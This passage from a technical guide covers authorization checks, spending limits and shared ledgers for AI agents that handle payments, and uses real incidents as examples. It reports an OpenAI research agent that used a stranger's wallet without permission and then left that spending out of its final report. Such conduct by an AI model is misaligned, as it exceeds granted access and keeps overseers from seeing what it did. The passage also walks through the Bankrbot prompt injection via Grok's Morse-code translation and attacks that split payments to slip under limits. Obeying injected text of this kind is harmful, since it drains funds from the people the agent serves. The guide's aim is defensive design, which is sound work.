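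The wallet worked like a very broad role, since the agent could send any amount of any token to anyone. The missing condition was a limit on the amount. A per-request limit of $500 would have allowed the agent's usual gifts and blocked this one, which was worth more than a thousand times what the stranger had asked for. The limit would have to be in dollars and use a token price from a source other than the agent. At Whale Alert's valuation, $300 bought about 36,000 tokens, and an agent that confused 36,000 with 52 million could easily get the conversion wrong too.

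A recipient check would not have suited this agent, because giving money to strangers was what it did. An ownership check would have passed, because the tokens were in its wallet. The small starting balance didn't protect Pash either, because tokens from strangers had raised the available funds from $50,000 to perhaps ten times that, without Pash deciding to trust the agent with more.

### Bankrbot and the message in Morse code

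Bankrbot is an agent that moves cryptocurrency on instructions that people post on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, the AI assistant on X. In May 2026 an attacker got Bankrbot to empty 3 billion DRB tokens out of Grok's wallet. CryptoSlate reconstructed the attack from posts on X, although someone had deleted the original message by then:

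1. Grok's wallet held a membership token that widened what it could transfer through Bankr. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the token there, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the attacker sent it.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok translated it in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the tokens.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and made the transfer.

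CryptoSlate values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer said 80% had been returned, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 unrecovered. The recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation.

The attacker did not need Grok's password or the wallet's private key. Bankr's rule was that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and the command came from Grok's account, so an ownership check based on the account would have passed. But the attacker had supplied the words, and Bankrbot had no condition that separated what Grok's operators wanted from what someone else had got Grok to repeat.

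A list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer, as long as the attacker could not add to the list through another post. Bankr's documentation already described such lists, but they evidently did not stop this payment. A low enough limit on the amount of each transfer would also have helped. With a $1,000 limit, the attacker would have needed at least 150 transfers to move the same sum, which would have given someone a chance to notice but would not have ruled out the loss.

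According to the developer, an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of chain between two models. A rewrite of the agent omitted the block, and Bankr added a stronger one after the attack. Blocking one account is still a weak general solution, because an attacker can look for another account that repeats text on request.

Lobstar Wilde and Bankrbot each lost the money in a single transfer, so the agents' speed and running time hardly mattered. Stopping either agent a minute after the transfer would not have reduced the loss.

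### Meta's support assistant

At Meta, the damage came from thousands of small requests over several weeks. The company introduced an AI support assistant for Instagram in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, the assistant could reset passwords and handle other account problems from start to finish. Attackers used it to take over accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account and that of a senior US Space Force official.

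In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers say they asked the assistant to change the email address on the target's account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says instead that the system sent password reset links to addresses not previously connected with the account. Either way, the attacker supplied an email address, received the message that should have gone to the owner, and used it to set a new password.

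The assistant's permissions covered password resets for other people's accounts, which a support tool needs. The missing condition was ownership, and a simple version takes one comparison:

```
allow send_reset_link if
    request.email = account.email
```

Here the ownership check is also a recipient check, because it compares the destination of the link with the address on file. It would have stopped the attack Meta describes. An amount check would not have helped, since the requests involved no money. The strict rule would also block account owners who have lost access to their old email address. They would need another way to prove ownership, and that exception would need its own check.

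In its letter, Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, which failed to compare the two addresses. This explanation is technically plausible. If it is right, the assistant did not override a working check, and an ordinary web form in front of the faulty code would have led to the same outcome.

Baran (2026), in *The Meta AI hack shows why agents shouldn't decide access*, explains the case differently, as both an identity failure, because nobody confirmed that the person asking owned the account, and an authorization failure, because the agent itself decided whether to allow the reset. Baran proposes a separate policy engine, which Baran's company, Cerbos, sells. The article appeared two days before Meta's letter, which weakens the case for an authorization failure because Meta attributes the missing comparison to ordinary code, not the model's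 judgement. Under either explanation, code outside the model must verify ownership before the reset goes through. To do this, a policy engine would have needed the correct email address from Meta's records.

Two-factor authentication, a check outside the assistant, did protect the accounts that used it. It requires a second proof of identity besides the password, so a new password was not enough to log in. Meta says that attackers could log in only to accounts without it.

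The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) show that the breach began on April 17, was discovered on May 31 and affected 20,225 people. That is about one account every three minutes for 44 days, a pace a small team of human attackers could match. Most of the harm therefore came from how long Meta took to notice. The total may be somewhat too high, because Meta wrote in its letter that its Nebraska count is an upper bound that could include owners who recovered their own accounts.

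Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, and *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company also removed the faulty code path. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that users were still losing accounts two days later and that members of hacking channels said the method still worked. If so, stopping the attack took a little longer than the official dates suggest.

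### A wallet the agent had no permission to use

On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research agent caused a different kind of failure, which Grigera Naón describes from OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked the agent to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there requires fees, paid in test tokens with little real value. The agent had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

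The agent first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, the sets of words that work as passwords to wallets, were public. It found a wallet with enough tokens and, according to its logs, considered whether it was allowed to use them. It decided this was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then paid the fees, finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending three months later, in an audit of earlier runs.

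Unlike Lobstar Wilde, Bankrbot and Meta's assistant, which all used access that their operators had given them, this agent used someone else's. On the network, the transaction looked like any other use of a known password, just as a purchase with a stolen key looks normal in the retailer's payment system. The sum was small, but the agent had no permission to spend any tokens from that wallet.

Checking the amount of each request on the agent's own account would not have helped, even with a limit of zero, because the transaction never went through that account. The relevant controls restrict which networks an agent can reach and which credentials it can use there. OpenAI has since added protections to keep models off the internet during similar tests, and monitoring that alerts security staff if a model connects without permission.

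## Checking each request before it runs

A role check passes the $9,500 refund, so a second check must compare the amount and the card with the retailer's rules. This check must run after the model produces the tool call and before the payment system moves any money. Systems usually split the work between an enforcement point, which holds the request and then releases or blocks it, and a decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns an answer.

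XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard from the industry body OASIS, popularized the split. NIST dates it to 2003 and credits it with first presenting the elements of what became ABAC. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that no longer ties the model to XML, keeps the same components.

### One refund, step by step

In XACML's terms, the $64 refund for the broken item would go through these steps:

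1. Before any customer writes in, the retailer's staff write the refund rules in an administration point, which makes them available to the decision point.
2. The agent calls `issue_refund`, and the enforcement point holds the call.
3. A context handler converts the call into the decision point's format, with the caller, the operation, the order number, the amount and the card.
4. The decision point also needs the order's price and the card that paid for it. The context handler gets them from an information point, here the order database, which returns $89 and the card ending in 4417.
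5. The decision point evaluates the rules and answers "Permit".
6. The enforcement point carries out any obligations that came with the answer, such as writing a log entry, and passes the call to the payment system.

A $9,500 refund request follows the same steps until step 5, which returns "Deny", and the agent receives an error instead of a confirmation. A detailed error helps the agent explain the problem to the customer, but it also reveals to an attacker which limit to stay under, so the retailer may prefer to log the details and return a vaguer error.

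A $450 refund on a $600 order should wait for a person's approval, but XACML has no decision that means "ask someone". Its four decisions are Permit, Deny, Not Applicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (the evaluation failed). The approval therefore has to be supplied as an attribute in the request. The enforcement point can hold the refund until a person approves it, then resubmit the request with a record of the approval. OASIS explicitly allows requests to be resubmitted.

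Separating the two components lets the retailer write a rule once and enforce it in several places, such as the support agent, the website and the call centre's software, but it also adds connections that can break.

### Failing closed

Sometimes the decision point can't give a clear answer, perhaps because the order database is down or nobody has written a rule for the request. The enforcement point must still either deny the refund, which is called failing closed, or allow it, which is called failing open.

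OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point, which differ in how they treat unclear answers. Leaving obligations aside, they behave as follows:

| Answer | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Not Applicable | Undefined | Deny | Allow |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Deny | Allow |

Only a deny-biased enforcement point reliably fails closed. With a permit-biased one, an attacker who overloads the order database could collect unchecked refunds. A deny-biased enforcement point also refuses a permitted request if it cannot carry out an obligation, so a refund that must leave a log entry won't run while the log is unavailable.

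Missing data can let a request through wrongly even with a deny-biased enforcement point. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty set of values. Suppose the retailer has a rule that denies refunds on orders with a fraud flag. If the flag is missing, the rule has nothing to match and doesn't apply, so another rule may permit the refund. A policy writer can mark the attribute as required, which makes its absence an error. Writing rules that allow refunds under stated conditions is safer still, because missing data then usually leaves a condition unmet.

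Even a formatting mistake can make a check fail open. Nirmata's *Policy Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026) describes connecting an external decision point to Amazon's gateway for agents. To allow a call, the connecting code returns the request that the gateway should forward. To deny it, the code must return only a reply for the agent. If a denial contains both, the gateway may ignore the denial and run the request. A payment could then go through even though the rules were correct and the decision log showed "deny". A company should therefore test its checks by sending requests that should be denied and confirming that nothing happened in the payment system.

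If the check fails closed, an outage in the order database stops every refund, including legitimate ones. This is reasonable because a customer can wait an hour for $64. The decision would be harder for an agent whose calls were urgent.

### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* applies this design to AI agents in a specification called the Open Agent Passport. The paper's author, Uchi Uchibeke, founded APort Technologies, which runs the reference implementation, so the performance figures come from a vendor testing its own product.

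A passport is a signed record of who an agent is, which kinds of operation it may perform (its capabilities) and within what limits. A policy pack is a set of rules for one kind of operation. The library has 21 packs, including one for refunds. Slightly simplified, the algorithm is:

```
authorize(call, passport, packs):
1   if passport.status is not ACTIVE:                deny
2   if call.capability is not in the passport:       deny   # the old role check
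3   find the policy pack for that capability
    if there is none:                                deny
4   if passport.assurance < pack.minimum_assurance:  deny
5   for each rule in the pack:
        if rule(call.arguments, passport.limits):    deny
6   if passport.limits.approval_required:            ask for approval
7   allow
```

Line 1 blocks an agent with a suspended passport, much as disabling an account would. Line 2 is equivalent to the role check. It tests whether the passport includes the refund capability, so the result is the same for a $64 refund and a $9,500 refund.

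The remaining lines add to the role check. Line 3 applies when the passport includes refunds but nobody has written refund rules. Under plain RBAC, such an agent could issue any refund, but here it can issue none. Line 4 checks how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind the passport, on a scale from self-declared to government identification and financial records. The sample refund pack requires only the level that a verified GitHub account provides, which seems low for an agent that moves money.

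Line 5 is the only one that uses the refund's details. The sample pack denies a refund if the amount exceeds the passport's per-transaction maximum, the currency is unsupported, or the reason code isn't on an approved list. With a maximum of $2,000, it denies the $9,500 refund.

Line 6 comes after the rules, so nobody is asked to approve a refund that breaks one. As written, the approval setting is a single yes or no in the passport, so it would send every refund to a person or none, and could not express the retailer's $200 threshold. The reference version does not implement this line, and companies that need approvals build them into their own applications.

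The specification requires five properties of any such check:

- **Determinism:** the same call, passport and rules always produce the same decision, with no model involved.
- **Completeness:** every valid input produces a decision.
- **Failing closed:** an invalid passport or a missing policy pack leads to a denial.
- **Non-bypassability:** a call cannot run unless the decision is "allow".
- **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed log entry.

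Most of these properties follow from the algorithm. Its rules can only compare numbers and look values up in lists, so they always finish, and each run ends in a signed decision. Non-bypassability doesn't follow, because the algorithm has no effect if the agent's software never calls it. *Before the Tool Call* lists non-bypassability as an assumption.

These simple rules can use only the call's arguments and the passport's limits. The refund pack cannot look up order 48213, so a $64 refund to the stranger's card ending in 0932 passes all three rules. The reason code gives little protection, because the model supplies it. The sample passport includes a daily cap, but this algorithm cannot enforce it because it keeps no running total.

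The specification explicitly excludes unintended side effects of permitted calls and attacks that work through content, because it evaluates actions, not text. A refund to the right card for an item that never broke is therefore outside its scope. The specification also excludes compromise of the agent framework, side-channel attacks, and attacks on the operating system's kernel.

In a benchmark of 1,000 requests per configuration, the hosted version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, and 99% of decisions took no more than 77. The median breaks down roughly as follows:

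| Part of the decision | Time |
|---|---|
| Looking up the passport | 20 ms |
| Evaluating the policy | 15 ms |
| Signing the decision | 10 ms |
| Handling the web request | 8 ms |

These figures leave out the network trip between the agent and the service, so an agent would wait somewhat longer. Running the check locally was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because Python had to start first. Either delay is tolerable for refunds. An agent that makes ten tool calls for a customer would spend about half a second on the hosted checks, while the tool calls themselves often take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds each. The benchmark does not measure checks that also fetch the order, which would take longer.

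### The refund rules in Cedar

Two open-source languages are common choices for writing such rules. Cedar comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Rego belongs to a general-purpose decision point called Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, the retailer's five rules about a single refund fit into one policy:

```cedar
permit (
    principal in Role::"refund-issuer",
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource is Order
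)
when {
    context.amount_cents > 0 &&
    context.amount_cents <= 200000 &&
    context.amount_cents <= resource.price_cents &&
    context.card == resource.paid_with_card &&
    (context.amount_cents <= 20000 || context.approved)
};
```

The part in parentheses after `permit` sets who may do what to which kind of thing. Its first two lines are the old role check. The `when` part contains the new conditions, joined by `&&` for "and" and `||` for "or". `context` holds details of this request, while `resource` is the order as the retailer recorded it. Amounts are in cents because Cedar's ordinary comparison operators work on whole numbers.

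Three refunds on order 48213, all without a person's approval, produce these results:

| Condition | $64 to card 4417 | $64 to card 0932 | $9,500 to card 0932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller has the role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At most $2,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| At most the order's price of $89 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Card that paid for the order | Yes | No | No |
| At most $200, or approved | Yes | Yes | No |
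| **Decision** | **Allow** | **Deny** | **Deny** |

The $64 refund to the stranger's card passes every check on the amount, including any spending limit, so only comparing the request with the order record catches it.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so it would deny the $450 refund on the $600 order. The retailer's code can check whether only approval is missing by evaluating the request again with `approved` set to true. If the result changes to "allow", the code sends the refund to a person for approval. If it is still "deny", the refund breaks another rule, so asking for approval would not help.

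According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar denies any request that no `permit` policy matches, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. Writing the retailer's conditions as a `forbid` policy instead would be riskier, because Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, which could happen if the order has no recorded price. If Cedar skips the `permit` above, the refund is still denied, but if it skips a `forbid`, a broader `permit` might let the refund through.

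A `forbid` policy is still useful as a second barrier. *Cedar Policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, by the technology consultancy Xebia, gives an example in which one policy permits a small-expenses tool for amounts under $50 and another forbids it for $50 or more. Cedar would deny the larger amounts without the `forbid` policy, but that policy would still block them if a colleague later added a careless `permit` for all expenses.

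Translating a rule into code can introduce small errors. An AWS example describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its code tests for an amount less than 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the same error in a rule that requires approval could let a refund through without it. Testing amounts just below, at and just above each threshold catches most errors of this kind.

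### Why the price and card must come from company records

Suppose a developer adds two arguments, `order_price` and `original_card`, to the refund tool to avoid a database lookup. The policy would look almost the same, but an agent following injected text could request a $1,900 refund to the card ending in 0932 and enter the same amount and card as the order price and original card. Both comparisons would succeed because the model supplied both values in each. If approval were also an argument, the model could fill that in too, and the refund would go through.

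NIST points out that a wrong attribute produces the wrong access, whether the error comes from carelessness, delay or malice. In its guide to ABAC, NIST adds that an organization may need to prevent anyone from altering an object's attributes to satisfy a request.

XACML addresses this by allowing each attribute to include its issuer. A rule can require that the original card come from the order database, so a value from any other source won't match. If the rule doesn't specify an issuer, XACML accepts a matching attribute from any source, including one that the enforcement point copied from the agent's call. Time of day poses a similar risk because the context handler must use any time included in the request instead of its own clock. If the enforcement point copied that time from the agent's arguments, the agent could pass an office-hours check at any hour.

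Rego makes the source of a value easy to see. By convention, `input` holds the request and `data` holds information loaded separately, so the rule about the card could be:

```rego
input.card == data.orders[input.order_id].card
```

The order number still comes from the agent. If the agent picks the wrong one, the check will look up a real price and card from another customer's order. Checking the link between the order and the customer's support ticket, as described earlier, catches this error as long as the retailer identifies the customer from the login and not from the message.

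Records can also be out of date. A cached copy of the order might not show that the customer cancelled an item this morning, or that a colleague has already refunded it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the exact object before deciding whether to allow the request. When the operation runs, ZTAC checks again that it reaches that object.

The simplest way to prevent refunds to the wrong card is to remove the card parameter from the tool and always refund the card originally charged, as Stripe's refund function does. The policy then doesn't need a rule for checking the card, which removes one possible source of error.

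### Amazon's AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. Its policy feature became generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between agents and their tools intercepts each tool call and checks it against Cedar policies before letting it through. Because the policies are separate from the agent's code, a security team can change a limit without modifying the agent.

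AWS documents how the gateway translates a tool call that refunds $450 on order 12345:

| Part of the Cedar request | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|
| Principal | The user identity in the caller's access token |
| Action | The name of the refund tool |
| Resource | The gateway itself |
| Context | The tool's arguments, here the order number and the amount |

This is enough to limit refund amounts, as in AWS's setup instructions, where a one-line condition restricts refunds to less than $1,000. It isn't enough to enforce the retailer's rules about price and card. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that access policies can use the tool's input but no other context, and cannot define new kinds of objects. The resource is always the gateway, so a policy can't check an order record, and AgentCore would reject the Cedar policy above. Adding the price to the tool's input would again mean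 relying on the model to supply it.

The retailer could still use AgentCore for the $200 and $2,000 limits and make the other comparisons in an interceptor or in the refund tool. An interceptor is a function that the retailer supplies and the gateway runs on each call. It could look up the order and refuse the call if the details don't match. The refund tool should declare its amount as an integer, because AgentCore converts other numbers to a decimal type that Cedar's `<` operator does not accept.

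AgentCore also has a log-only mode, which evaluates requests and records the decisions without enforcing them. A company can apply it to a single policy, as AWS explains, or to the whole policy engine, as AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* shows. This mode is useful for finding out how many legitimate refunds a new rule would block. But an engine left in log-only mode blocks nothing, even when its logs record denials, so an auditor should check the mode as well as the rules.

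### Where to put the check

The retailer could enforce its rules inside the agent's software, at a gateway, in the payment service or in its own database. The location determines what information the check can use and who can bypass it.

| Location | What the check can use | Who can get around it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent framework | The tool, its arguments and possibly the conversation | Code in the agent's process, or a thief with the key | Depends on the framework and its settings |
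| Gateway | The caller, the tool, its arguments and any records someone connects | Anyone with the key and a direct route to the payment system | If it fails closed, every agent behind it loses its tools |
| Payment service | The original charge, the card and earlier refunds | Hardly anyone outside the payment company | No refund goes through |
| Company database | Orders, customers and recorded refunds | Database administrators, and payments that don't depend on the database | The database rejects the change |

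A hook is a function that the agent framework calls before it runs a tool. It is the easiest check to add, and the Open Agent Passport has production versions for Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and other frameworks. The framework calls the hook regardless of what the model writes, so the model cannot skip it. But the hook usually runs in the same process as the agent. In *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, Stevens (2026), writing for the consultancy Sakura Sky, builds such a check for Google's agent framework and warns that it constrains only a misled model. Stevens assumes that any code in the agent's process can use any credential the agent holds. An agent that can run its own scripts could therefore use the retailer's key to send a refund straight to the payment system.

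A gateway runs separately from the agent, so it can keep the payment key away from it. This only works if the retailer moves the key to the gateway and blocks other network routes. If the old key remains in the agent's configuration, the agent can bypass the gateway. A gateway also conveniently applies one set of rules to all of a company's agents, but an outage affects all of them too.

A check in the payment service is the hardest to bypass, because every refund passes through that service, including one sent with a stolen key. The service also has the best record of the original charge. But it doesn't have the retailer's $200 threshold or the support ticket, and a retailer usually cannot add its own rules to another company's service. The retailer can get most of the benefit by building a small refund service that alone holds the payment key and makes every comparison before using it.

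A database can enforce limits on any program that writes to it. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a design in which an interceptor and a policy engine check each call, and the data store then restricts which rows and columns the user can see. This works well for reading data because the database controls the data, but a refund moves money at the payment company. A database rule can prevent a bad refund only if the software records the refund first and waits for the database to accept it before paying.

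These checks can be combined, but a restriction can get lost between them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail to anyone, and the mail service accepts it. The retailer could have the same problem if its gateway approved the $64 refund but left the agent to send the request, since the agent could change the amount after approval. The component that checks the refund should therefore also send it, using the same order, amount and card it checked.

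## Limits that add up across requests

A per-request limit bounds the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. If the retailer's only check is its $200 limit, an agent that sends 60 refunds a minute for ten minutes can pay out $200 × 60 × 10 = $120,000. An attacker who wants $9,500 can ask for 48 refunds of just under $200 each. *Before the Tool Call* calls this "structuring", which means splitting a payment so that each part passes a check the whole payment would fail.

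The retailer's $5,000 daily cap cuts the possible loss over ten minutes from $120,000 to $5,000. An attacker reaches the cap in 25 seconds with twenty-five refunds of $200, and every later request that day fails. If the total resets at midnight, an attacker who starts just before then can collect $10,000 within a minute. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this, but the software must then store the time and amount of each refund instead of a single total.

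Under a daily cap, losses can still add up from day to day. If the cap is $5,000, an attacker who goes unnoticed can take up to $100,000 in 20 days. The actual loss would be lower because honest refunds use part of the cap. If they use $1,500 a day, the attacker can take at most $3,500 a day, or $70,000 in 20 days. An attacker who keeps the daily total just under the cap also causes no denials, so staff reading the log have no obvious reason to investigate.

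### What each limit stops

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 10 refunds an hour | A sudden burst | $48,000 a day in $200 refunds |
| Daily cap | $5,000 a day | A fast drain, however the attacker splits it | A slow drain at or below the cap |
| Per-recipient total | $300 per customer in 30 days | Repeated claims by one customer | $30,000 to an attacker with 100 accounts |
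| Lifetime budget | $20,000, then a person must renew it | A slow drain, after four days at the daily cap | Up to $20,000 before each renewal |

A rate limit restricts the number of requests but not the amount of money refunded, so it is weak on its own. Combined with a daily cap, it gives someone a chance to notice a problem before the agent reaches the cap. At ten refunds an hour, the agent needs at least two hours to use up the $5,000.

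A lifetime budget needs more attention. Legitimate refunds of $1,500 a day would exhaust $20,000 in about 13 days, so a person would have to review the account and renew the budget roughly every two weeks. If renewal becomes automatic, the budget works like the daily cap over a longer period. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated purchasing agents and found that budgets that reset each period let through 72% of an attack spread over three periods. A single budget for the whole attack did no better, since it either halted ordinary work or had no effect. A retailer probably needs a short-term limit for sudden losses and a long-term one for gradual losses, and will have to adjust the long-term limit with experience.

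### The running total

All four limits depend on earlier requests, so enforcing them requires a record of those requests. The Open Agent Passport's rules keep no running total, so the $25,000 daily cap in its sample passport has no effect without an external counter. At the sample's maximum of $5,000 per charge, an agent making 60 charges a minute would spend $300,000 in one minute, twelve times the daily cap.

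The rules stay deterministic with such a counter, because the same call with the same total still gives the same answer. A planned version of the specification adds running totals over a sliding period, kept separately for each agent. Separate totals would not enforce the retailer's cap if a second agent or call centre staff also issued refunds.

In the models described earlier, an administrator usually changes an attribute such as a role or a department. In addition to such attributes, Park and Sandhu's 2004 usage control model allows mutable attributes, which change as a result of access, such as a prepaid balance that falls with each purchase. The day's refund total is a mutable attribute. A $64 refund raises it from $1,310 to $1,374, and the next decision uses the new figure. A policy can specify whether the update happens before, during or after the access. This timing matters for payments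 because an update after the payment leaves a period in which the total is wrong.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a runtime monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids something that happens at an identifiable point and that no later step can undo. The daily cap is a safety property because a particular refund takes the total above $5,000. "Every customer with a broken item eventually gets a refund" is not, because the agent could always issue a missing refund later. The monitor also has to observe every step the policy mentions, so even a perfect monitor on one agent cannot enforce a total that includes another agent's refunds.

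### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose the retailer has refunded $4,900 today, and two customers each ask for $100. The agent's software handles the conversations in parallel:

| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total, $4,900 | | $4,900 |
| 2 | | Reads the total, $4,900 | $4,900 |
| 3 | $4,900 + $100 is within the cap, so allow | | $4,900 |
| 4 | | $4,900 + $100 is within the cap, so allow | $4,900 |
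| 5 | Pays, records $5,000 | | $5,000 |
| 6 | | Pays, records $5,000 | $5,100 |

Each check was correct for the figures it used, but the retailer has paid $5,100. Here each refund writes back the total it calculated, so the record shows only $5,000 and an auditor sees nothing wrong.

A $100 overrun is minor, but an attacker can make it much larger. If 600 requests for $200 each all read a total of zero before any of them records a payment, all 600 pass. The exposure then returns to $120,000, the same as with no cap.

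Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the same error with agents that spend money on calls to language models. When a parent agent delegated to several others at once, spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs where the code did not lock the shared budget, and in none of the 30 runs with a properly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, and 11 cases in the catalogue involve this kind of parallel delegation. The reports come from public GitHub issues selected because something had gone wrong, so they show that the failure recurs in separately written software but not how common it is.

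### Reserve first, then pay

The repair is to make checking the total and claiming part of it one indivisible operation. The ledger, which is the record of what the retailer has spent, then needs two figures: money already paid and money reserved for refunds in progress. A $100 refund goes through these steps:

1. **Reserve.** The ledger adds the amounts paid and reserved to the new $100. If the sum is within $5,000, it adds $100 to the reserved amount. No other request can read or change the figures in between.
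2. **Pay.** The refund service sends the refund to the payment system.
3. **Commit.** When the payment system confirms the refund, the ledger moves $100 from reserved to paid.
4. **Release.** If the payment system refuses the refund instead, the ledger subtracts $100 from the reserved amount, and another refund can use it.

An ordinary database can do the arithmetic of step 1 in one statement, with amounts in cents:

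```sql
UPDATE refund_ledger
SET reserved = reserved + 10000
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND paid + reserved + 10000 <= 500000;
```

If the statement changes no row, the refund service denies the request. In the example, the total for refund A is $4,900 + $0 + $100 = $5,000, so the service reserves the last $100. The total for refund B is $4,900 + $100 + $100 = $5,100, so the service denies it. Which customer waits depends on the order of arrival, but the retailer never pays more than $5,000.

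The same transaction should store an identifier for the reservation. Otherwise a repeated confirmation could move the $100 twice, and a crash after step 1 could leave $100 reserved for a refund that nobody can trace.

The method dates back to O'Neil's 1986 escrow method for databases. Mohammadi applies it to agents with ledgers at several levels, so that a request must fit within the limits of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. Reserving and confirming across three levels took a median of 2.6 microseconds in a test that kept everything in one computer's memory. A ledger that must survive a crash would also have to write each change to disk, but the delay should still be small compared with the time the payment takes.

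### Several agents with one budget

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy a single item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one item. Each stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items. With a shared reservation, the first purchasing agent claims the only permitted purchase, leaving none for the second.

*Global Coherence* (2026) states the general result that agents checking only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. With a budget of 10, two agents may each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. More careful checking by either agent doesn't help, because neither has the total. The two solutions are the shared ledger and dividing the budget beforehand, for example by giving each of two refund agents $2,500 a day. Fixed shares need no communication between the agents, but one agent may refuse a refund while the other has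 $2,000 left.

Dividing a budget between agents also takes care. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library for coordinating agents. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library deducts the child's allowance from the parent's budget, so they cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave its child minus $1,000 would have gained $1,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings for a whole session, including one on irreversible effects, and these can only be lowered as agents delegate. Zhou and Zhang point out that its guarantee assumes a system that makes admission decisions one at a time, the same condition that the two $100 refunds violated.

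Mohammadi's simulation shows that limits on individual agents can fail to contain their combined losses. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. A price alert made all of them more likely to buy at the same time. With only individual limits, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. A shared ledger kept every run within the tolerance.

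These overruns depend partly on the simulation's settings, because Mohammadi chose how strongly the alert affected the agents. Recorded runs from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, provide some evidence that real agents do act together. In the runs Mohammadi examined, agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them produced the same external effect. One document containing a planted instruction in a shared help centre could therefore steer many refund agents at once, so the shared total matters more than the number of agents might suggest.

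The simulation also tested an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the individual limit. The separate checks let all of it through, while the ledger let through $459,000, however small the pieces. That is more than $250,000 because the ledger counted only 52% of each payment, a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover. Such discounts are risky because, when the ledger counted half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. A retailer should count refunds at face value.

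An alarm that halts all agents once losses reach the limit is a poorer substitute, because it reacts to payments that have already gone out. Losses ended 3% over the tolerance when they were reported instantly and at 2.2 times the tolerance when they were reported late.

An attacker can deliberately use up a shared cap. Someone who obtains 25 refunds of $200 just after midnight exhausts the day's $5,000, and every honest customer has to wait until the next day. In the simulation, one misbehaving workflow cut another workflow's throughput to 48%. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised that to 89%. The retailer could similarly reserve part of its cap for refunds that a person has checked.

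### Retries and unknown outcomes

Sometimes the refund service requests a $100 refund and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, or the payment system may have paid and only the confirmation was lost. If the service tries again, the customer may receive $200.

The usual protection against paying a refund twice is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt at one operation. A payment system that supports such keys recognizes the second attempt and doesn't pay again. The key has to identify the refund rather than the message, because the system would treat a retry with a new random key as a separate refund.

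Agents make this harder than ordinary programs do. A script repeats the same request with the same key, but Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may react to a timeout by making a new plan. It may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool, so duplicate detection misses the repetition. After a timeout on the $64 refund, for example, the support agent might try two refunds of $32, or offer $64 in store credit.

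The refund service should therefore create the key from the order and the item rather than let the model choose it. Two requests for the broken item on order 48213 would then share a key, whatever their wording or amount. The store-credit tool would need to use the same record, or the customer could still receive both a refund and store credit. Checking the total of an order's earlier and pending refunds against its price also helps. That check would block a second $64 refund on this $89 order, but would allow it on a $600 order.

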